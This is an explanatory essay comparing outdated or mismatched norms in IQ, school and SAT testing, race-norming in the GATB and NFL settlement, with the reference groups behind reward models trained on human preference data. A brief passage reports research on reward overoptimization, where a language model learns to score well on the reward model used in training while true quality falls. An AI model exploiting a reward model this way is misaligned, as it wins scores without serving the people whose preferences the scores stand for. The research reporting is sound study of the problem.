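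Individual differences are a good reason to distrust small pools, even balanced ones. If 60% of a population prefers A, then 20 people drawn at random will have a majority for B about 13% of the time. With 100 people, this happens less than 2% of the time. Matching the 20 people to the population by age and gender would not help much if those traits explain little of the difference between individuals.

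*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) reports that preferences were similar across demographic groups. In the study, 550 people made about 23,000 judgements on everyday dilemmas, such as whether a manager should admit to being afraid of layoffs. Each dilemma offered two actions, one of which showed a trait such as empathy or assertiveness. Women chose the more empathetic action in 41% of judgements and men in 43%. Raters from England and from the United States both chose it in 42%. The largest gap between sizeable age groups was six percentage points.

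Those figures are averages over many dilemmas, so they could hide disagreements about particular ones. If young people favour the empathetic action in one dilemma and older people favour it in another, both groups can average 50% while disagreeing each time. A reward model learns from the particular comparisons, so two pools of raters with equal averages are not necessarily interchangeable. The study also compared people only by nationality, age and gender, not by politics, ethnicity or religion, and most of the raters were American or British.

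Taubenfeld and colleagues also gave the dilemmas to 25 language models. Where people divided about evenly, on average a model gave the same recommendation more than 90% of the time. The researchers told the models to choose one action and didn't test whether reward training caused this consistency. But the finding fits the earlier arithmetic, in which training turns a narrow majority into a nearly uniform answer.

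### Values inherited from the starting model

Developers usually make a reward model by retraining a language model that has already learned from vast amounts of text, so that it gives scores. Replacing the annotators doesn't change that original model. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) investigated how much the original model's value biases persist after retraining.

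Researchers asked reward models questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and collected each model's score for every word and word fragment in its vocabulary. Then they used a word list from psychology to compare the scores of agency words, which concern individual goals (such as "success"), with those of communion words, which concern relationships (such as "love").

Among ten leading public reward models, those built on Meta's Llama ranked agency words higher than those built on Google's Gemma did, and communion words lower. The top ten answers from a Gemma-based model included, on average, five communion words and no agency words. Llama-based models averaged 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

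The public models differed in other ways too, so the researchers trained their own from a small Llama model and a small Gemma model, using the same comparisons, settings and Bradley–Terry loss for both. Since the labels were identical, different annotators could not explain any difference between the two reward models. The Llama version still favoured agency words and the Gemma version communion words. In a run with about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed early in training, then stopped narrowing about a third of the way through.

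More data reduced the gap. In experiments with 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons, it took roughly 100,000 to overcome the difference between Llama and Gemma. The choice of dataset mattered little. But reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from the other two after 100,000 comparisons, and a pair of reward models from another team still differed strikingly after more than 630,000. That team had used a training method designed to preserve some of the original language model's abilities, which may also have preserved its values.

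The difference between Llama and Gemma exists before anyone trains a reward model. To show this, Christian and colleagues reversed the usual calculation. If training changes a language model's odds of writing A instead of B, the reward difference that would produce the change is

r(A) − r(B) = β × log(odds after / odds before)

With Gemma as the model before training and Llama as the model after, this gives the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama. The researchers gave little weight to words that neither model was likely to write, since tiny probabilities can produce huge ratios. "Freedom" then had the highest score and "Love" one of the lowest. They compared 21 pairs of Llama and Gemma models of various sizes, and "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21.

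One-word answers to sweeping questions are unlike most chatbot use, although earlier work by some of the same researchers found similar patterns in slightly longer answers. The experiments also followed only two kinds of value closely, and other values might need more or less data to change. Still, the result matters for projects that recruit diverse annotators, because their datasets are often small. The opening turns of PRISM's conversations yield at most about 48,000 comparisons, and a reward model trained only on these might reflect its starting model as well as the participants. The people who wrote the text that Llama and Gemma learned from are in effect another group that influences the rewards, and no annotator survey includes them.

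### Annotators who contradict themselves

Annotators in a new pool may also have no settled opinion about some responses. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in two datasets in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. In PRISM, they found 683 cases where a participant had rated nearly the same exchange twice. The two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 136 of these cases (20%). One participant rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

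The second dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful prompts are, from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues compared how each of 100 people rated pairs of prompts with the same meaning but different wording. In 17% of cases, the person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person rated a request for help with sabotaging a nuclear reactor at 100 and a reworded version of it at 0.

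The more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average than the less consistent half. Removing highly inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. A developer could therefore change many harm labels without recruiting anyone new, just by deciding how much inconsistency to tolerate.

It isn't clear that the filtered labels are better. An annotator who rates every prompt at 100 is perfectly consistent and extremely strict, while one whose ratings average 50 has much more room to vary. Selecting for consistency could therefore favour strict annotators even if they don't judge more carefully. Removing annotators at random would also flip some close verdicts, so only part of the 18.6% may be due to inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

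They also found that demographic, political and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency. A developer who replaced one demographic mix with another should expect a similar problem in the new pool. Repeating some comparisons would help detect it.

Annotators may understand the task differently. One may think a "helpful" response is an informative one, while another looks for emotional support. Repeating questions won't reveal this, because each annotator can answer consistently, and their disagreement will look like a difference in preferences. A new pool would bring its own interpretations of the word. The developer could instead give the original annotators a more precise definition and ask them to judge the same responses again. If most of the disagreement disappeared, it was probably caused by the instructions rather than the choice of people.

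## Test norms and preference data that go out of date

Even a norm sample that matches the population perfectly will stop matching it as people change. Psychologists have measured this well for IQ, because they have often given the same people an old test and a new one. Preference data also go out of date, but in several ways at once, and few studies measure each one separately.

### Rising IQ scores

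In 1984 the political scientist James Flynn showed that Americans had been getting better at IQ tests for decades. The average IQ had stayed near 100 only because publishers kept resetting it. Flynn collected studies in which the same people had taken two tests with norms from different years. Suppose a group of children averages 106 on a test with norms from 1950 and 100 on a test with norms from 1970. If the two tests measure the same thing, the difference must come from the norm samples. An average performance in 1970 would have scored 106 on the 1950 norms, a gain of 0.3 points a year.

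Flynn's 73 studies covered about 7,500 people aged 2 to 48. White Americans of all ages gained 14 IQ points between 1932 and 1978, at a roughly steady 0.3 points a year. Any single comparison could mislead, because people who take the new test second have had practice, publishers change some questions, and either norm sample may have been unusual. These errors are much less likely to explain a steady trend across dozens of studies.

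At that rate, the effect of old norms is easy to calculate:

IQ on old norms = IQ on current norms + 0.3 × age of the norms in years

If scores rise by 0.3 points a year, someone who would score 70 on current norms scores 76 on norms that are 20 years old. This difference matters because an IQ of about 70 is the traditional cutoff for intellectual disability. About 2.3% of people score below 70 on current norms, but only 0.8% do on the old norms, where the population averages 106. Nearly two thirds of the people who should fall below the cutoff therefore score above it on the old norms.

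The rate of 0.3 is an average, and rates differ greatly between kinds of score. Pietschnig and Voracek's 2015 meta-analysis covered 271 samples, with almost 4 million people from 31 countries. Full IQ scores rose by 0.28 points a year, but scores for reasoning about unfamiliar problems rose by 0.41 and scores for learned knowledge by only 0.21. Norms 20 years old would therefore add about eight points to a reasoning score and four to a knowledge score. The meta-analysis also found that the gains had shrunk in recent decades, according to Wikipedia's *Flynn effect*.

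In some places the trend has reversed. Bratsberg and Rogeberg, in *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused* (2018), found that Norwegian conscripts' scores rose for men born up to the mid-1970s and then fell. The same fall appeared among brothers, so a change in which families had children can't explain it.

Some school tests have also needed easier norms. The publisher Renaissance updated the norms for its reading and mathematics tests with data from 2022/23, after pupils' scores had fallen. WestEd's *Why Updated Assessment Scores Are Changing How Educators Measure Student Progress* explains that the same performance now earns a higher rank, so schools will probably identify fewer pupils as needing help, even though the pupils are doing no better than before.

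A new edition usually changes the questions along with the norms, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes to a change in scores. *The woodcock reading mastery test* (2005) avoided this by comparing two editions of a reading test with identical questions. The norms alone changed the scores of 899 young pupils by five to nine points on average, in the opposite direction to the Flynn effect. Either children's reading had become worse or the two norm samples differed in some other way, but the comparison can't show which.

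### Diagnoses and death sentences

Tomoe Kanaya, Matthew Scullin and Stephen Ceci studied what happens when American schools switch to an IQ test with new norms, using the records of children schools had tested more than once for special education. Children with IQs somewhat below average lost about five points when they moved from the 1974 edition of the Wechsler children's test to the 1991 edition, and more of them received a diagnosis of intellectual disability. The researchers compared them with children who took the same edition twice, so the drop was not simply the result of a second test.

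This creates what Science News' *IQ Yo-Yo* calls a yo-yo effect, in which diagnoses become rarer as a test's norms age, then rise sharply when a new edition arrives. National figures fit this pattern. The number of pupils receiving services for intellectual disability fell for 12 years, then began to rise soon after the 1991 edition appeared. School policies were changing over the same years, so the national figures are weaker evidence than the children's own records. Science Daily reported that IQ scores can also affect adults' Social Security benefits and recruits' suitability for some military careers.

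The stakes are highest in death-penalty cases. In *Atkins v. Virginia* (2002), the US Supreme Court ruled that executing people with intellectual disabilities is unconstitutional, but it left the states to decide who qualifies. In 2014 it ruled that a state can't treat an IQ of 70 as an exact cutoff, because IQ scores have a margin of error. The Court has not decided whether judges must also correct scores for old norms.

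Lower courts disagree about the correction. In 2005 a federal appeals court told a judge in Virginia to consider evidence of the Flynn effect, while Kentucky's highest court refused to adjust scores for it. In 2016 the federal appeals court that covers Alabama, Florida and Georgia held that judges may consider the effect but don't have to. The same test performance can therefore count differently depending on where a trial takes place.

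Whether the correction is right depends on what the cutoff means. If disability means scoring well below other people of the same age today, a score on old norms compares the defendant with the wrong people and should be corrected. If it means being unable to do certain things, an improvement in other people's scores doesn't affect whether the defendant is disabled. US law combines the two ideas, because a defendant must also show difficulties in everyday life. A practical objection to the correction is that 0.3 points a year is an average across many tests and people, so a particular defendant's score may be inflated by more or less.

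*Hamm v. Smith* could have clarified how courts should read borderline IQ scores. The open question was whether and how states may consider several scores together, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cruel and Unusual Punishments Clause's Ban on Executing the Intellectually Disabled* (2026). Joseph Smith, on death row in Alabama, had five scores between 72 and 78, SCOTUSblog reports. On May 21, 2026, the Supreme Court dismissed the case 5–4 without answering the question, according to The Arc's *Hamm v. Smith Explained*. The lower court's ruling stands, so Alabama can't execute Smith.

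The dismissal leaves the disagreement about old norms unresolved, and that disagreement matters for scores like Smith's. With a correction of 0.3 points a year, a score of 74 falls below 70 if the norms were 14 years old.

### How every state came out above average

In the 1980s, American schools had a similar problem with achievement tests. John Cannell, a physician in West Virginia, noticed that the state's pupils kept scoring above the national average even though the state was poor. He then surveyed the other states. *Nationally Normed Elementary Achievement Testing in America's Public Schools* (Cannell, 1987) reported that all 50 states were above the national norm for elementary pupils. Commentators named this the Lake Wobegon effect, after a fictional town where all the children are above average.

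The count of 50 states is less reliable than it sounds, because only 32 tested their pupils statewide. In the other 18, Cannell's group telephoned the largest school districts and asked whether they were above or below the national average. In all, 2,857 of the 3,503 districts with results (82%) were above the national average. Researchers who looked into the finding mostly accepted it but disagreed about the cause.

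Publishers blamed their old norms. Paul Williams, research director at CTB/McGraw-Hill, told Education Week (1988) that pupils had actually improved since the norm groups took the tests. The company's comparison found that scores on its California Achievement Test rose by about 10 percentile points between 1978 and 1985.

A rise of that size could account for most of Cannell's headline finding. It would put 60% of pupils above the old midpoint, a shift of about 0.25 SDs. But district averages vary much less than individual pupils' scores. If district averages have an SD of 0.3 (with the SD of pupils' scores as 1), the same shift puts about 80% of districts (Φ(0.25/0.3)) above the old average. If state averages have an SD of 0.15, it puts about 95% of states above it, even though the typical pupil has improved only modestly.

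However, old norms can't explain high scores on new tests. The publisher of the Metropolitan Achievement Test set the norms for a new edition in 1984–85, and schools first used it the following year. Pupils in Arkansas and Oklahoma, two states that did poorly on other measures, immediately scored around the 60th percentile. At the rate in CTB/McGraw-Hill's study, year-old norms should add only one or two points.

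Cannell thought that the norms were too low from the start and that teachers then taught the questions on the test. Norm groups took the test without special preparation and included special education pupils, whom schools often left out of later testing. Schools also used the same questions for years. When Washington, D.C., replaced a 17-year-old test with a five-year-old one, elementary scores fell by 20 percentile points.

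Linn, Graue and Sanders (1990), in *Comparing State and District Test Results to National Norms*, examined how much of the results old norms could explain. One check was the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test that is given to a sample of pupils and that schools have little reason to teach to. NAEP results did not show gains as large as those on commercial tests. According to ASCD's *The New Mythology About the Status of U.S. Schools* (1995), the researchers concluded that part of the gains came from pupils' familiarity with a particular form of the test.

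This also weakens the publishers' defence. If pupils score higher in a renorming study partly because their teachers know the test, the study overstates how much they have learned.

A follow-up in one large, poor urban district came closer to separating the two causes. Until 1986 the district used a test that Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991) call Test C in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*. It then switched to Test B, which had norms seven years newer. In 1990 the researchers gave Test C again, to 840 third-graders. The scores are grade equivalents, so a score of 3.7 is typical of students in the seventh month of third grade, and was the national average for the time of testing.

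| Typical school's score | Mathematics | Reading | Vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test C, 1986 | 4.25 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Test B, 1987 | 3.7 | 3.0 | Not reported |
| Test B, 1990 | 4.3 | 3.1 | 3.6 |
| Test C again, 1990 | 3.83 | 3.4 | 3.4 |

In mathematics, scores fell by more than half a school year when the district changed tests, then recovered within four years. Harder norms and an unfamiliar test both contributed to the fall. But pupils in 1990 also scored about four months lower on Test C than pupils in 1986. The questions and norms were the same both times, so old norms can't explain that difference.

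Koretz and colleagues also rescored the 1990 results for Test C on newer norms, which lowered mathematics scores by only a month or two. This suggests that the norms caused perhaps a fifth to a third of the original fall and that lost familiarity caused most of the rest. The reading results fit this explanation less well, since reading scores fell further and hardly recovered on Test B.

Pupils might have made less effort on a test that didn't count. To check, the researchers gave some pupils an alternative version of Test B with different questions. The scores were within a month of the official ones, so low effort was probably not a serious problem.

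In *The Source of Lake Wobegon*, Phelps objects that nobody can check a study of an unnamed district and unnamed tests, and he blames lax security and cheating instead. His own comparison, which covers only 18 states, supports this weakly. After adjustment for NAEP results, the 6 states with tight security were 8.9 percentage points above the norm, and the 12 with lax security were 10.6 above it. In any case, cheating and drilling would have the same effect on norms, because both raise scores on a familiar test without a matching rise in what pupils know.

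Cannell wanted publishers to set new norms every year. *Normed Tests Skewed To Find Most Pupils 'Above Average'* (Rothman, 1987) reports that one official compared this to redefining the pound every time you gain weight. Officials said yearly norms would hide real progress and would be expensive.

### Old preference data in new reward models

Developers often reuse preference data for years. HPSv3, from 2025, was trained partly on Pick-a-Pic data from 2023, and Yang's 2025 audit included a reward model trained on UltraFeedback, also from 2023. Outsiders don't know how much data from 2022 and 2023 remains in commercial reward models.

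Old comparisons can make a reward model inaccurate if language models now write better responses than those in the data, people's preferences have changed, or developers now recruit different annotators. Better responses are the closest parallel to outdated test norms, because they resemble examinees who perform better than the norm sample did. A change in annotators resembles a change in who takes a test. Changing preferences have no real parallel in test norms, because a norm sample's opinions don't decide which answers are correct.

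### Responses that outgrow the data

When examinees improve, old norms make everyone's IQ too high but don't change how they rank. A reward model can rank responses incorrectly, because it has to extrapolate from the responses annotators judged to ones unlike them. Suppose most pairs in an old dataset contain one correct answer and one mistake, and the correct answers are usually longer. A network can fit these choices by rewarding correctness, length or some of both. If a newer language model writes two correct answers of different lengths, a reward model that learned to reward length will score the longer one higher, even if people would prefer the shorter.

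Meta tried to prevent this by collecting new comparisons every week from the latest version of Llama 2. It warned that a reward model's accuracy can drop quickly without examples of the new responses. As Llama 2 improved, annotators judged more pairs to be nearly equal. Meta's helpfulness reward model agreed with annotators on 80.7% of pairs where they found one response significantly better, but on only 54.7% where they found one negligibly better.

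This makes falling accuracy hard to interpret. If half the pairs are clear and half are close, those two rates give an overall accuracy of about 68%. If four fifths are close, overall accuracy falls to about 60%, even though the reward model is as accurate as before on each kind of pair. Some of the fall would be unavoidable, because people are also inconsistent about close pairs.

Newer benchmarks for reward models have the same problem. *RewardBench 2* (2025) uses newer prompts and responses than the original RewardBench, and reward models score about 20 points lower on it on average. But they must pick the best of four responses instead of the better of two. A model that picks the better of two responses 90% of the time would pick the best of four only 73% of the time if its errors were independent. So we can't use the 20-point drop to measure how much accuracy reward models lose on newer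 responses.

Anthropic ran a more controlled test in its 2022 project. It trained two reward models on about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons each, one using only comparisons of an early model's responses and the other using a mixture that included responses from later, better models. Workers preferred the language model trained with the mixture. More data can't explain this, because both datasets were the same size. A change in annotators might explain part of it, since Anthropic was adding workers from Upwork during the project.

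Anthropic's project also included an experiment much like the one with Test C. The researchers split their comparisons at random and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then trained a language model to score well on one reward model and checked its responses with the other. Both scores rose together at first, but later the score from the reward model used in training became higher. The language model had learned to do well on that particular reward model, much as pupils can learn to do well on a particular test. Both halves of the data came from the same annotators and period, so neither changing preferences nor new annotators could have caused the gap.

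Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far this can go. They used a large reward model in place of people, so the "true" preferences could not change. Smaller reward models learned from its choices, and the researchers then picked the response that a smaller model scored highest out of a growing number. The true score followed

true score = d(α − βd)

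Here d measures how far the selected responses have moved from the language model's usual ones, and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. The true score rises until d reaches α/(2β) and then falls, even as the score the smaller model assigns keeps rising. Preference data can therefore become inadequate within a single project, however short, once the responses have moved far enough from those the annotators judged.

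### People who change their minds

Small changes in opinion could reverse a close ranking. In the A/B/C example, A loses first place to B if 5 in every 100 annotators switch from group 1's view to group 2's, which cuts group 1's share of the labels from 70% to 65%.

There is good reason to expect such changes. A long answer with headings and bullet points may have impressed people in 2022 but may annoy people who now read dozens of them a week. To measure this, researchers would have to show people the same responses several years apart, and none of the main preference datasets does so. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (2024), which proposes giving older labels less weight, had to simulate the change. In one experiment, it switched the labels from one reward model's choices to another's.

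Repeated labels within a single study provide a baseline for measuring how preferences change over time. The contradictory ratings in PRISM show that people give different answers even when their tastes have had little time to change. Suppose annotators repeat 80% of their choices after a week and 75% after three years. Only the extra five points of disagreement could be due to a lasting change, but a study without the one-week figure would attribute all 25 points to it.

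Public votes cover a longer period but are harder to interpret. On Chatbot Arena, a model that won most of its contests in 2023 would lose most of them against the better models of 2025, even if voters' tastes had not changed. The clearest test of whether tastes have changed would be to keep pairing the same old models and see whether the results change. But *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), an audit of Chatbot Arena, found that the site had stopped showing most of the models it once ranked.

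The mix of questions that visitors ask can also change the result. Suppose model X beats model Y in 70% of votes on casual questions but only 40% of votes on programming. If programming makes up a fifth of the questions, X wins 64% of the votes. If it later makes up four fifths, X wins only 46%, even though voters' preferences on each kind of question haven't changed.

Chatbot Arena's *Does Style Matter?* (2024) estimated how much length and formatting affected votes. Adjusting for both moved GPT-4o mini down the ranking and Claude 3.5 Sonnet up. Repeating the analysis each year would show whether voters' preference for long, heavily formatted answers is weakening, but because voters are anonymous, it wouldn't show whether individual people had changed or different people had started to vote.

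### A different group of annotators

Test publishers have long had to deal with changes in who takes a test. Average scores on the SAT, the American college entrance test, fell during the 1970s. According to ASCD, the most careful analyses attribute 50 to 75% of the fall to changes in test-takers' backgrounds, such as social class and type of high school. Analysts could estimate this only because they had records of those backgrounds.

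Developers with similar records could do the same for preference labels. Suppose 70% of the labels in an old dataset came from general annotators and 30% from specialists. General annotators choose A over B 60% of the time, and specialists 30% of the time. The overall share for A is

0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 30% = 51%

If the developer reverses the mix, so that specialists supply 70% of the labels, the share for A falls to 39%. A loses its majority even though neither group has changed its view. If the new labels give A only 35%, the other four points of the drop must come from differences within the groups, which could be due to changes of opinion, new instructions or different individuals.

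The mix of annotators has shifted from general workers toward specialists, but researchers have not isolated the effect of this change over time. HPSv3's annotators agreed more, for example, but the dataset also had new images and an entry test as well as new annotators. Annotators' growing use of chatbots makes the effect harder to isolate, because it can change the labels that the same person gives.

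A developer could separate these causes by having both former and new annotators judge a fixed set of old comparisons, known as an anchor set. If the former annotators now choose differently more often than their usual inconsistency would explain, their preferences have probably changed. If they choose as before but the new annotators don't, the change in annotators is the more likely cause. If both groups agree with the old labels but the reward model does badly on new responses, those responses probably differ too much from the ones in its training data.

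## Disputes over changing the reference group

Replacing a reference group changes what a score means and can change who gets a job or a payment. The College Board compared everyone who took the SAT with a newer reference group. The US Employment Service and the National Football League's (NFL) concussion settlement instead compared people with others of their own race. Developers who correct reward models for differences between annotators face some of the same choices.

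### The SAT's new reference group

In its early years, the SAT had a new reference group at every sitting. Dorans (2002) explains in *The Recentering of SAT Scales and Its Effects on Score Distributions* that the College Board set each sitting's average to 500 on a scale from 200 to 800. By 1940 it was clear that this was unfair to anyone who took the test alongside stronger candidates. The College Board therefore fixed the verbal scale on the 10,654 people who took the test in April 1941, and tied the mathematics scale to it a year later. For the next five decades, a score of 500 meant an average performance in that group.

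The College Board kept no description of the old reference group. Bracey (1990), in *S.A.T. Scores*, relied on a former colleague who had taken the test in 1937. The colleague thought the group was mostly from affluent families in the Northeast, headed for selective private colleges, and probably mostly white men. The replacement group, more than a million students due to finish high school in 1990, is much better documented.

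| | 1941 group | 1990 group |
|---|---|---|
| People | 10,654 | 1,052,000 |
| Women | Probably a minority | 52% |
| White | Probably a large majority | 67% |
| Black | No record | 9% |
| Hispanic | No record | 6% |
| Asian American | No record | 7% |
| Verbal mean, old scale | 500 | 422 |
| Mathematics mean, old scale | 500 | 475 |

From April 1995, the College Board set the 1990 group's average verbal and mathematics scores to 500, a change it called recentering. An old verbal score of 420 became 500, and most other verbal scores also rose by 70 to 80 points. In mathematics, an old 380 became 430, but scores around 600 hardly changed.

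Critics called this score inflation. The education historian Diane Ravitch said in *SAT, ACT Scores Up, But Racial Gaps Remain* (Ponessa, 1996) that the College Board had "basically destroyed the idea of standards" by hiding students' weak verbal scores behind an average of 500. She later complained that the new baseline made it impossible to follow the trend since the peak of the 1960s. *SAT Recentering Defines Down Success* (1995), in the student newspaper The Dartmouth, made a similar point and added that the new scale left fewer scores to separate the best students.

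The College Board replied that students' ranks and percentiles would stay the same and that it would publish tables for converting old scores to new ones. *S.A.T. To Realign Scores for First Time in Half a Century* (Diegmueller, 1994) reports that the Board made the change mainly because people misread the old scale. Many parents and teachers thought that a score below 500 was below average. Many also thought that 450 in mathematics was as good as 450 in the verbal test, although the mathematics score was below average and the verbal score was above average. The College Board's president, Donald Stewart, told Ponessa, "We reflect today's college-going population, not the population of 1941."

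Recentering didn't change the difficulty of the questions, so the charge of lower standards is weak if it means that the test became easier. The fall in the average also doesn't show that similar students were doing worse. Bracey pointed out that white students with a parent who held a graduate degree averaged 1,018 in 1990 (484 and 534 on the two sections), slightly above the 1941 group's 1,000. This comparison depends on a guess about who was in the 1941 group, but it fits the analyses that traced much of the 1970s fall to changes in test-takers' backgrounds.

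The complaint about top students has more merit. An old verbal score of 690 became 760, so the 11 possible scores above it, from 700 to 800, were reduced to four. However, some of the old distinctions were false. Dorans explains that a perfect paper sometimes converted to only 770 or so, but the College Board reported it as 800. A student who missed one of the 85 questions could therefore lose 30 or 40 points.

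The promise about ranks holds for each test but not for the total, which colleges often used. We can check this by applying Dorans's conversions to two hypothetical students.

| | Old verbal + mathematics | Old total | New verbal + mathematics | New total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First student | 570 + 380 | 950 | 640 + 430 | 1,070 |
| Second student | 280 + 690 | 970 | 360 + 680 | 1,040 |

The second student, perhaps a recent immigrant who is strong in mathematics, goes from 20 points ahead to 30 points behind because recentering raised verbal scores by more than it raised high mathematics scores. New MMPI norms could similarly change which scale is a person's highest.

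Recentering also narrowed the gap between the median mathematics scores of Black and white students from 120 points to 90. The share of each group that reached a given level of performance did not change, so the watchdog group FairTest had some reason to tell Diegmueller that this was a "cosmetic change".

A committee had considered a new reference group in 1961 and advised against it, partly because it expected users to resent the change. The verbal and mathematics averages were then about 20 points apart, but by 1990 the difference was about 50. Dorans, who worked for the company that produced the test, concedes that measurement experts normally recommend new numbers when the meaning of a score changes. The College Board kept the familiar 200-to-800 range, marked new scores with an "R" until 2001, and published 13 conversion tables. It replaced the new scale only when it redesigned the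 test, after the study described in its *Scaling for the SAT Suite of Assessments* (2017).

### Percentiles within racial groups

The General Aptitude Test Battery is a set of tests that state employment offices used to decide which job seekers to send to employers. Offices used to choose at random among everyone above a minimum score. In 1981, the US Employment Service introduced scores based on race, according to *Civil Rights* (1991), a Reason article that attacked the practice. Each applicant got a percentile within one of three groups: Black workers, Hispanic workers, or everyone else.

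For one family of jobs, a Black applicant with a raw score of 283 and a white applicant with 327 both got a percentile of 70, so they ranked equally. Employers didn't learn an applicant's group or the size of the adjustment. *Reason* describes an applicant whose handout explained the percentile as a comparison with "people nationwide".

The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, set up a committee to review the system. In *Recommendations for Referral and Score Reporting*, a chapter of its 1989 report, the committee called it deceptive to hide the separate norm groups from applicants, but it supported adjusting the scores. Its reasoning is easiest to follow in its comparison of 136 carpenters' test results with their supervisors' ratings.

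| | White carpenters | Black carpenters |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the test, good at the job | 60 | 8 |
| Passed the test, poor at the job | 9 | 5 |
| Failed the test, good at the job | 11 | 8 |
| Failed the test, poor at the job | 11 | 24 |

Among carpenters who passed the test, 13% of white carpenters and 38% of Black carpenters did poor work, so by this measure the test was too generous to Black carpenters. But among carpenters who did good work, 15% of white carpenters and 50% of Black carpenters had failed the test, so by this measure it was too harsh on Black carpenters. The numbers are small and the supervisors may have been biased, but the conflict doesn't depend on either problem. When two groups have different average scores, an imperfect test will usually fail at least one of these two standards of fairness.

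The committee also worked out how large an adjustment the second standard requires. Let m be the difference between the groups' average test scores and r the correlation between test scores and job performance, with both measured in SDs. If a given score predicts the same performance in both groups, the groups' average performance differs by rm. That difference in performance accounts for r × rm, or r²m, of the difference in test scores. The rest is what separates equally good workers from the two groups:

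adjustment = (1 − r²)m

When r is 0.3, a typical value for this test, the adjustment is 91% of the full difference, so percentiles within groups are nearly right. A perfect test would have an r of 1 and need no adjustment.

The committee then compared the main options, assuming that Black and Hispanic applicants scored 0.9 standard deviations lower on average. If offices used a raw-score cutoff that referred 20% of other applicants, they would refer only 4% of Black and Hispanic applicants. Using percentiles within groups would raise that to 20%, while the correlation between scores and performance would fall only from 0.22 to 0.20. Under less favourable assumptions, the correlation fell from 0.23 to 0.18. The committee considered such losses trivial when an employer hires one applicant in three, but not when there are ten or twenty good candidates for each job.

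It was less satisfied with the norm groups, which consisted of people who already had jobs, while the people being scored were applicants. The difference between groups also varied widely across jobs, ranging from 0.65 to 1.10 SDs in the middle half of 72 jobs. A single national adjustment was therefore too large for some jobs and too small for others.

As a compromise, the committee proposed that offices refer everyone who would qualify under either the raw ranking or the adjusted one. Employers would see each applicant's percentile, labelled with its reference group, and the applicant's estimated chance of being an above-average worker. These chances differ much less than percentiles do. An applicant at the 16th percentile of all test-takers would have a 38% chance, and one at the 84th would have a 62% chance.

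The strongest opposition came from the Justice Department. William Bradford Reynolds, who had led its civil rights division, argued that scoring by race was intentional discrimination and so violated both the Constitution and the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The committee's statistics on how well the scores predict performance couldn't resolve this objection, which was about whether the government may treat two individuals differently by race.

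Congress sided with Reynolds on this point. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 banned adjusting employment test scores, or using different cutoffs, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The same law confirmed that workers can sue over a test that excludes far more of one racial group than another, unless the employer shows that the test is relevant to the job. Employers could therefore be liable for the results of scores they weren't allowed to adjust. Because the ban includes sex, psychologists who screened police recruits with the MMPI-2 needed norms that combined men and women.

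### Race-adjusted norms in the NFL settlement

The 1991 ban covers employment tests but not medical ones, so neuropsychologists could keep using separate norms for Black and white patients. These norms became controversial after 2015, when a federal judge approved a settlement between the NFL and about 20,000 retired players, more than half of them Black. The settlement offered a player with dementia up to $3 million, depending on its severity, his age and the length of his career.

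To qualify, players took tests of abilities such as memory and attention. Examiners converted the raw scores to T scores, often with norms that adjusted for race as well as age, sex and education. They then looked for scores far below the level they would have expected from the player when healthy. For early dementia, the threshold was roughly 1.8 standard deviations below that level.

Suppose healthy white men of a certain age and education average 50 raw points on a test, healthy Black men average 44, and both groups have an SD of 10. A player who scores 31 is 1.9 SDs below the white average and counts as impaired by that standard. He is only 1.3 SDs below the Black average, so he doesn't count as impaired when compared with that group. The cutoff for impairment is 32 points or below for a white player and 26 or below for a Black player.

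Neuropsychologists developed separate norms for a good reason, to avoid diagnosing healthy people with dementia. In this example, if scores are normally distributed, a single cutoff of 32 wrongly flags 3.6% of healthy white men and 11.5% of healthy Black men. Separate cutoffs lower the second figure to 3.6%. For a patient, a false diagnosis can mean needless fear, the wrong treatment and the loss of a driving licence.

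Separate cutoffs also miss more disease. If dementia lowers everyone's score by 15 points, the shared cutoff of 32 detects 62% of Black patients with dementia, but the separate cutoff of 26 detects only 38%, the same share as for white patients. A doctor can test a missed patient again the next year, but a player missed under the settlement lost his payment.

Race was also a poor stand-in for the things that cause healthy people's scores to differ. Reading level, a rough measure of school quality, explains much of the difference in scores between older Black and white Americans on such tests. Many of the players had been to college, so a norm sample of other Black men may have been a poor guide to how a particular player would have scored before his career. An old test score or school record would have been a better baseline.

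Two retired players, Kevin Henry and Najeh Davenport, sued over the practice in 2020. They said the NFL had challenged Davenport's claim because the examiner hadn't adjusted his scores for race. The league answered that the settlement had never required race-based norms and that doctors had developed them to reduce bias. The judge dismissed the suit but ordered the two sides in the settlement to address the issue. In 2021 the league agreed to drop race from the calculation, and the judge approved the change in March 2022. By that August, rescoring 646 Black players' tests had qualified 61 of the players for dementia payments.

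### Measurement error or real difference

The aptitude battery and the concussion settlement both used norms that raised Black people's scores relative to white people's. This helped job seekers, because a high score led to an interview, but it harmed injured players, because a low score led to a payment. Whether an adjustment helps or harms a group therefore depends on how people use the score.

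Whether an adjustment is accurate is a separate question. As with the MMPI, a gap between two groups' average scores can come from the test, from a real difference between the groups, or from both. Subtracting the whole gap is correct only if none of it reflects a real difference. Suppose that of the six points between healthy men in the NFL example, four come from schooling and two from undiagnosed illness in the Black norm sample. Adjusting by six points would hide two points of real illness, while not adjusting would leave a bias of four points. No one can tell from the average scores alone how the six points divide. The Research Council's committee could estimate a suitable adjustment only because it had supervisors' ratings as a second measure.

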